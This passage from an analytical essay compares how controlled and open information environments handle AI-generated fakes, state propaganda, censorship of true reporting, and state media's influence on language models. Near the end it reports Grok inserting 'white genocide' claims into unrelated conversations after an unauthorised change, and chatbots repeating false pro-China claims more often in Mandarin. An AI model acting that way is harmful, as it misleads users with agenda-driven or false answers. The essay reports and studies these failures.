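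### An earthquake and a hurricane

None of these studies involved synthetic content, but two disasters in 2025 give a first look at what happens to it in each environment. On 7 January an earthquake in Dingri county, Tibet, killed at least 126 people. A picture of a small child in a hat, trapped under rubble, spread across Chinese platforms. The child had six fingers on one hand, and the picture's maker had generated it with AI the previous November. Chinese media exposed the picture as fake within days, and police in the neighbouring province of Qinghai detained a user who had linked it to the earthquake.

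Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October as a Category 5 storm, four weeks after OpenAI released Sora 2, its video generator. Fake clips showed sharks in a hotel pool and a wrecked airport in Kingston. The news agency AFP found dozens of fakes on TikTok, many still carrying Sora's watermark, and TikTok removed more than two dozen after AFP pointed them out. Jamaica's information minister asked people to rely on official channels.

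| | Tibet earthquake | Hurricane Melissa |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known fakes | One picture of a trapped child | Dozens of videos of sharks, floods and ruins |
| Who dealt with them | Police, platforms and state media | Journalists, then TikTok, with warnings from the government |
| Speed | Days | Days |
| Accurate reporting | State media; foreign reporters need permission to enter Tibet | Jamaican and foreign reporters, slowed by power and internet failures |

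Neither environment clearly did better at removing fakes. Nobody measured how many people saw or believed them, and video generators improved so much between January and October that Jamaica had the harder task.

The accurate reporting differed more between the two disasters. Jamaica's death toll rose to 45 over several weeks as rescuers and journalists reached cut-off towns. Tibet's reached 126 on the first day and stayed there. Rescuers may have found everyone quickly in a thinly populated area, or officials may have stopped publishing new counts. Independent reporters could not go and check, so outsiders cannot tell a well-run rescue from a concealed toll. This is the same problem as the uninformative denial, and deleting every fake picture would not solve it.

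### The bridge that did not fall

On 24 November 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security published ten cases of AI-generated rumours from the year. In the best known, a user surnamed Ma used AI to make a video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon breaking apart while tourists fled, and added a caption advising people to stay at home. Global Times reports that he wanted followers, that the video caused panic, and that the police took "criminal compulsory measures" against him, a term that covers detention and bail. Others faced lighter, administrative penalties, including a person surnamed Sun who had made up a story about a 4.6 billion yuan seizure of smuggled rare earths.

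The ministry published no view counts or removal times, so the cases show that the police can find and punish people who make fakes, but not that they kept anyone from believing the fakes. A false rumour that a bridge has collapsed is easy to disprove, because any tourist can film it still standing. Part of the Hongqi bridge in Sichuan did collapse on camera a year earlier, in November 2025, and state media reported it promptly. The police had closed the bridge to traffic the day before. So China does not hide every disaster, and it is probably quicker to report one that makes the authorities look competent.

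People also falsely claim that genuine content is AI-made. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a man in Yangzhou who said this about a company's real video of a car drifting. He also invented a story about a self-driving vehicle hitting a street cleaner. The police treated both claims as rumours that harmed a business.

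During a flood, a false claim that real footage is fake could stop people from leaving their homes. A controlled environment has an advantage here because it can punish whoever makes the claim, while an open country usually has to answer with better evidence. The advantage disappears if an official makes the claim, because he benefits from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend") and nobody may contradict him.

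### What would count against brittleness

The claim would be of little use if calm years and protests both confirmed it, calm years because the trouble was still hidden and protests because it had come out. These findings would count against it.

| Finding that would weaken the claim | Observed so far? |
|---|---|
| A controlled state warns the public of a new danger as early as an open one | Not in Wuhan; yes for some visible accidents |
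| Few people evade censorship in a crisis | Largely yes, in 2020 |
| Censorship models stay accurate during unrest | Unknown for current models |
| A controlled state limits the harm despite a late warning | Yes, by China's own figures, in 2020 |
| Open countries waste the early warnings they get | Yes, in February 2020 |

Central control delays the first warning of an unfamiliar danger and makes official denials less informative, and both effects matter most in an emergency. The record does not show, however, that control makes a system brittle. In China it has not led to mass evasion or a lasting loss of control, and a state that learns of a danger late can still act forcefully. It is unclear whether the damage builds up over decades. In a review of the research, *Information Control in Autocracies*, Talgatova (2026) concludes that the field has no definitive understanding of the long-term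 effects on public opinion or stability.

Researchers could run a fairer test inexpensively during the next pair of comparable disasters. They could sample popular posts in each country every hour for a week and record how many were fake and how long each stayed up. They could also ask a few thousand people each day how many people they thought had died, then compare the answers with a later independent count, though in Tibet that count would be the hardest part to get.

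## What governments do with control over content

An authority that can delete a fake picture of a trapped child after an earthquake can also delete accurate reports that embarrass it and spread falsehoods of its own. Governments do both. The best account of how Chinese officials produced content before AI comes from a leak.

### Officials posing as citizens

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Workers had written to the office to claim credit for comments they had posted while posing as ordinary citizens. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 of these comments and used them to identify similar ones across the country.

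The Chinese government's online commentators almost never argued about politics or taunted foreign countries. Journalists, scholars and Chinese internet users had all assumed that they argued with the government's critics. Among posts by people whom other users accused of being paid commentators, 65% did argue about politics or taunt foreign countries. Most of the real commentators praised China, the Party's revolutionary history or other patriotic symbols, and they coordinated their timing. King and colleagues concluded that they aimed to change the subject when a discussion might lead to protest. Censors likewise tolerated a good deal of criticism, which helps Beijing supervise local leaders, but stopped discussions that could bring people onto the streets.

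King and colleagues estimate a national total of about 448 million comments a year. They extrapolated this from one district, so it is much less certain than their findings about content, but it suggests that labour was never a serious obstacle. At two minutes each, the comments would take about 15 million hours, the full-time work of roughly 7,500 people. The Chinese state could easily afford that many people, although a language model could write the comments for around $45,000, assuming 100 tokens each and a price of $1 per million tokens.

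AI could make it practical for governments to argue with millions of critics one by one, which takes far more work than posting slogans. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI is most persuasive in that kind of exchange. No comparable leak has shown whether Chinese officials now use AI this way.

### AI propaganda for home audiences

A Philippine case looks much like the old Chinese method, except that AI wrote the comments. In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning ChatGPT accounts linked to a marketing company in Manila, which had used them to write large numbers of short TikTok and Facebook comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. OpenAI did not show that the government had paid for the work.

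For *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (2026), Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley interviewed 93 people in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, where democracy has weakened. They found that local political, economic and social conditions shaped the use of generative AI more than its technical abilities did. Politicians added it to methods they already used, such as crude edits and bots. Interviews can show what people close to politics have noticed, but they cannot measure how much AI propaganda circulates or who believes it. The study also did not cover closed autocracies or secure democracies, so how they would compare remains unclear.

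Other work supports the idea that politicians fit AI into existing habits. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, argues that the focus on deceptive deepfakes leads people to overlook a much wider range of political uses. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa’s strongmen stay in power*, African rulers are using foreign interference methods on their own voters, borrowing from a template that Russia's Wagner Group mercenaries developed.

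Propaganda can fail even when a government's allies dominate the media, as they did in Hungary under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. In autumn 2025 his political director, Balázs Orbán (no relation), shared an AI-generated video in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar appeared to promise pension cuts. Viktor Orbán lost the election in April 2026. An essay on the American site Tech Policy Press took this as proof that disinformation is no "political magic trick". The warning against exaggeration is fair, but election results are weak evidence about whether propaganda persuades voters.

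In China, recorded incidents of public dissent have continued to rise while digital control has tightened, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. Better recording may explain some of the increase.

### Television in Turkey

When Turkey voted in May 2023, pro-government companies controlled about 90% of its media. At a campaign rally, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan showed a video that appeared to link his rival, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, with a leader of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group that Turkey, the EU and the United States list as a terrorist organization. The video combined two unrelated clips, an edit that doesn't require AI.

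Andı, Çarkoğlu and colleagues (2025), in *Authoritarians Do It Better?*, surveyed 1,529 people face to face a few months later and asked how close to the truth they found six campaign claims. More than half followed political news on television every day, and 63% never followed it in newspapers. The table shows how belief in the claims, on a scale from 0 to 100, varied with media use and voting, after adjusting for ideology, age, education and other differences.

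| | Belief in claims against the government | Belief in claims against the opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Watches pro-government television | 6 points lower | No significant difference |
| Watches opposition television | 7 points higher | No significant difference |
| Reads pro-government newspapers | 5 points lower | 6 points higher |
| Votes for the opposition alliance | 13 points higher | Not in the model |
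| Votes for the government alliance | Not in the model | 15 points higher |

In a survey in Turkey by Andı and colleagues, viewers of pro-government channels were more likely than similar people to reject accusations against the government, including a partly true one that the central bank had squandered $128 billion. They were not significantly more likely to believe smears of the opposition. Television may therefore have helped the government mainly by protecting it from criticism. This is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that traditional media, above all television, drove misinformation while social media had little overall effect. Viewers also choose their channels, so the survey cannot show that television changed their minds.

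The opposition misled voters too. Kılıçdaroğlu accused the government of bringing in 10 million refugees, but the UN's refugee agency counted about four million. In *Why Misinformation Thrives in Autocracies*, Bocskay suggests that opposition parties may use such claims to get noticed in media that favour the government. If she is right, control over the media makes both sides less accurate.

The Turkish government also judged what counted as false. The presidency's Communications Directorate, which worked for the candidate who had shown the spliced video, published weekly bulletins on disinformation that mostly denied claims without offering proof. A 2022 law made spreading disinformation a crime. Andı and colleagues describe the term as vague and the law as a way to censor critics.

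### Fakes from elected leaders

Donald Trump posts synthetic media more openly than most elected leaders. In 2025 he shared AI videos of Gaza rebuilt as a luxury resort, of Barack Obama under arrest, and of himself in a fighter jet dumping sludge on protesters. Most viewers probably recognised these as mockery or fantasy.

In January 2026, the White House posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a lawyer whom federal agents had arrested over a protest at a church in Minnesota. The homeland security secretary had earlier posted a version in which Armstrong looked calm, but the White House's version showed her sobbing. Journalists exposed the change quickly because the original was already public.

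Altered pictures can also harm people whose stories are true. An April 2026 essay in Tech Policy Press accused Trump of making real Iranian women protesters "look synthetic". When a leader does that, the protesters' own government can more easily claim they were made up.

The First Amendment strictly limits what the American government may suppress but places almost no limits on what it may say. An open environment therefore restricts government censorship much more than government propaganda. The main protection against government fakes is that reporters can expose them without going to prison.

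The EU's rules reach further, at least formally. The AI Act counts public authorities among the deployers of AI systems, so a ministry that published an unlabelled deepfake could breach Article 50. But each member state decides to what extent regulators may fine its public bodies.

### Removing what is true

A rule against harmful content can cover true statements if it does not require them to be false. China's 2023 campaign to protect companies online targeted invented reports, but also "malicious" attacks that collected negative information about a company, all of which could come from court records and audited accounts.

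Other Chinese rules target content for its mood or plot rather than its accuracy. In September 2025 the CAC opened a two-month campaign against content that stirs up negative emotions. Its examples included the idea that hard work is useless, which nobody can fact-check. The broadcasting regulator has also campaigned against formulaic microdramas.

Some governments punish accurate statements. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, and in practice courts treat the defence ministry's account as the truth. The opposition politician Ilya Yashin received eight and a half years in prison for contradicting that account in a YouTube broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. UN investigators documented dozens of unlawful killings there.

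Officials can also stop collecting or publishing data. China's statistics bureau suspended publication of the youth unemployment rate after it reached a record 21.3% in June 2023. When the bureau resumed publication months later, it excluded students from the calculation, and the rate was much lower.

### The commentators who went quiet

*The Costs of Silence*, by the accounting researchers Zhenghai Chi and Bin Ke, measures how the 2023 company campaign affected the information available to investors. The campaign ran from March to July, and some local authorities continued it afterwards. Officials reported removing more than 86,000 pieces of misinformation and over 8,000 accounts across several platforms.

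Chi and Ke compared 357 popular commentators whose accounts disappeared from the stock forum Guba with 8,581 who kept theirs. In 2022, commentators with a more negative tone were already somewhat more likely to lose their accounts. During and after the campaign, the link between tone and deletion was about 50% stronger.

The survivors posted 6.8% less than before, relative to ordinary active users. Their tone became more positive, but only by 0.015 on a scale one point wide. They cut positive posts by 7.3% and negative ones by 1.1%, so the campaign seems to have reduced how much they posted more than it changed their tone.

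Chi and Ke used share prices to test whether the campaign had removed falsehoods or useful warnings. Well-informed investors learn little when a company announces its results, so the price should barely move that day. Suppose a share trades at 100 and the coming results justify a price of 90. If commentators have spread well-founded doubts, the price may already have slipped to 93, and it falls by three on the day. If they have kept quiet, it may still be at 99, and it falls by nine, so anyone who bought in the meantime loses more.

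Chi and Ke compared 1,189 companies whose message boards had many negative commentators with 1,189 similar companies whose boards had fewer, from 14 months before the campaign began to 14 months after. Once it began, share prices in the first group reacted more strongly to results, and the change came from companies with disappointing news. The group's share prices also predicted the next quarter's earnings less accurately. If the campaign had mainly removed lies, both effects should have been the opposite.

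Chi and Ke inferred from prices that valid information was lost, but they never checked whether the deleted posts were true, which is an important gap. Regulators did not publish a list of the companies they were protecting, so Chi and Ke had to identify the likely targets from earlier posts. Earnings at those companies fell relative to the others after the campaign began, which makes it harder to separate the effect of censorship from that of falling earnings. However, the two groups had shown no diverging trend beforehand, and the result fits the loss of accurate bad news on the same forum after real-name registration.

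Chi and Ke suspect that regulators were serving the companies instead of investors, but their evidence is indirect. Deleting negative posts would help a weak company whether or not the company had asked regulators to delete them.

### State text in the training data

Carragher and Carley found that chatbots cite state-controlled outlets. Chatbots also learn from state media during training. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues trace how this happens. They combined 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that they had linked to government scripts with 198,872 news articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought.

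| Study | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open training data | Searched 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models, for long passages shared with the state texts | 1.64% matched, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia |
| 2. Memorised phrases | Gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state texts | Models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as many as for common web phrases |
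| 3. Extra training | Trained Llama 2 13b, a model with public weights, on additional state-scripted news | After 6,400 articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80% of the time |
| 4. Chinese against English | Asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and had nine people compare the answers | They judged the Chinese answer kinder to China's government 75.3% of the time |
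| 5. Real questions | Repeated the comparison on several models with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese websites | The same pattern in every model |
| 6. Other countries | Compared answers in English and the local language for 37 countries | The less free the press, the more the local-language answers favoured the government |

In the first study, the share of matches rose to almost 24% for documents on some political subjects. Only 12% of all matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other websites, where people and organisations had repeated the official wording. An AI company that blocked every known official site would still collect about 2.7 million matching documents.

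The third study is the only one in which the researchers changed a model's training data. They trained copies of Llama on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same events, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the copy trained on web pages. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese and also appeared in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

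However, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that models give extra weight to text they have seen recently. In commercial training, state articles mix with a vast amount of other text, so 6,400 of them would have much less influence than in the experiment.

As a control, the nine judges also compared Chinese and English answers to questions unrelated to China. They picked the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance. The gap between the two languages was larger in larger models. When another AI model was the judge, it picked the Chinese answer as more favourable 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus.

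The cross-national study is correlational, and countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to differ in many other ways. The study covered only languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, so that local media would supply much of the text. The pattern held when Waight and colleagues used Chinese or Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, so a peculiarity of English is unlikely to explain it. None of the audits shows which answer is more accurate. A favourable answer can be right, and English-language reporting on a country can be unfairly harsh.

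Nobody outside the companies can trace a particular article into a commercial model, so the argument that state text influences these models rests on several studies, which fit together well. State text is in the public training data, commercial models can recite it, training a model on more of it shifts the model's answers, and the shift appears in the languages where one would expect it. Patriotic writing by ordinary people could explain part of the difference between languages, but not why scripted articles shifted Llama's answers more than other news about the same events.

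The models in the paper are old, so the team repeated the work on newer ones and found that two years of improvement had not removed the problem. The pattern appeared again across 38 countries with GPT-5.5. Current models produced the state phrases much more often than the older ones, and all were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, strongly favoured the Chinese government in both languages.

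The researchers have no evidence that any government has set out to influence chatbots this way, though they expect governments to try. State media already have an economic advantage because they can afford to publish free of charge, while many independent newspapers charge readers and some are suing AI companies for using their articles. The mechanism is not always harmful. A smaller study of official vaccine schedules suggests that public health agencies influence chatbots in much the same way.

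### Asking in Mandarin

In July, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*). It asked about each claim neutrally and then as a user who already believed it. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33% of their Mandarin answers and 24% of their English ones. Stock propaganda phrases, such as the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones.

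One claim was that eight million Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. The French company Mistral's chatbot said there was no credible evidence for this when asked in English, but confirmed it and cited Xinhua when asked in Mandarin. Microsoft's Copilot cited a site in a network of 13 fake news outlets that the French government says are run by Chinese state media employees.

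These chatbots were quoting live web pages, so the falsehoods may not have come from their training data. Cleaning up that data would not stop a chatbot from repeating falsehoods in state articles it finds online.

| Subject of the claim | Repeated in Mandarin | Repeated in English |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 38% | 33% |
| The West | 25% | 15% |

The chatbots did worst on Taiwan, even in English. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media report little local Taiwanese news, which leaves Chinese state outlets to fill the gap. Taiwan's quick corrections may therefore not reach chatbot users unless someone also publishes them widely in forms that chatbots retrieve and treat as reliable.

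The sample is small, with 220 answers in each language. The overall difference of nine points is only about two standard errors, and it is less certain than that because all the answers concern the same ten claims. Comparisons between individual chatbots mean very little because each gave only 20 answers per language. Meta's rise from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, for example, is from two answers to five. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly worse in English. The overall result is credible mainly because it agrees with the much larger audits by Waight and colleagues.

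### The power of private owners

Defenders of central control can still argue that private owners act as censors in open countries, and they can now cite chatbots as new examples. Waight and colleagues mention two. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the software. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. No voter or court had approved either design. Elon Musk controls both Grok and X, where he has posted false election claims.

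The reply is right that these owners face few checks, but their power is less complete than a state's. Musk can close a user's account but cannot imprison them. Users publicly exposed the faults in Grok and Gemini, and they could switch to competing services.

How much platform owners can hide depends on how many of them act together. Suppose a country has five equally popular platforms and each person uses two of them, chosen at random. A true report appears on every platform whose owner doesn't remove it.

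| Platforms that remove the report | People who never see it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 100% |

A government that can give orders to all five platforms can hide the report from everyone, but a single owner can't hide it from anyone because people also use the other platforms. If each person used only one platform, a single owner could hide the report from 20% of the population. Chatbots may bring that situation closer, because a person who relies on one assistant has no second answer to compare.

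The reply is most convincing where an owner and a government want the same thing. Musk worked for the Trump administration in early 2025 while he owned X, and an April 2026 Tech Policy Press podcast called X a preferred tool of American propaganda. An owner who works closely with the government has little reason to expose its fakes, and the government has little reason to investigate the owner.

Even then, the reply supports legal duties on owners better than it supports central control. When a state directs the platforms, users still depend on the judgement of a few powerful people, and the state can also arrest anyone who complains. The EU's rules on advertising archives and researchers' access to data, which X broke, at least let outsiders look for signs of manipulation. Chatbots need similar rules. After the South Africa episode, xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions so that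 anyone could spot such a change, but it does so voluntarily and can stop at any time.
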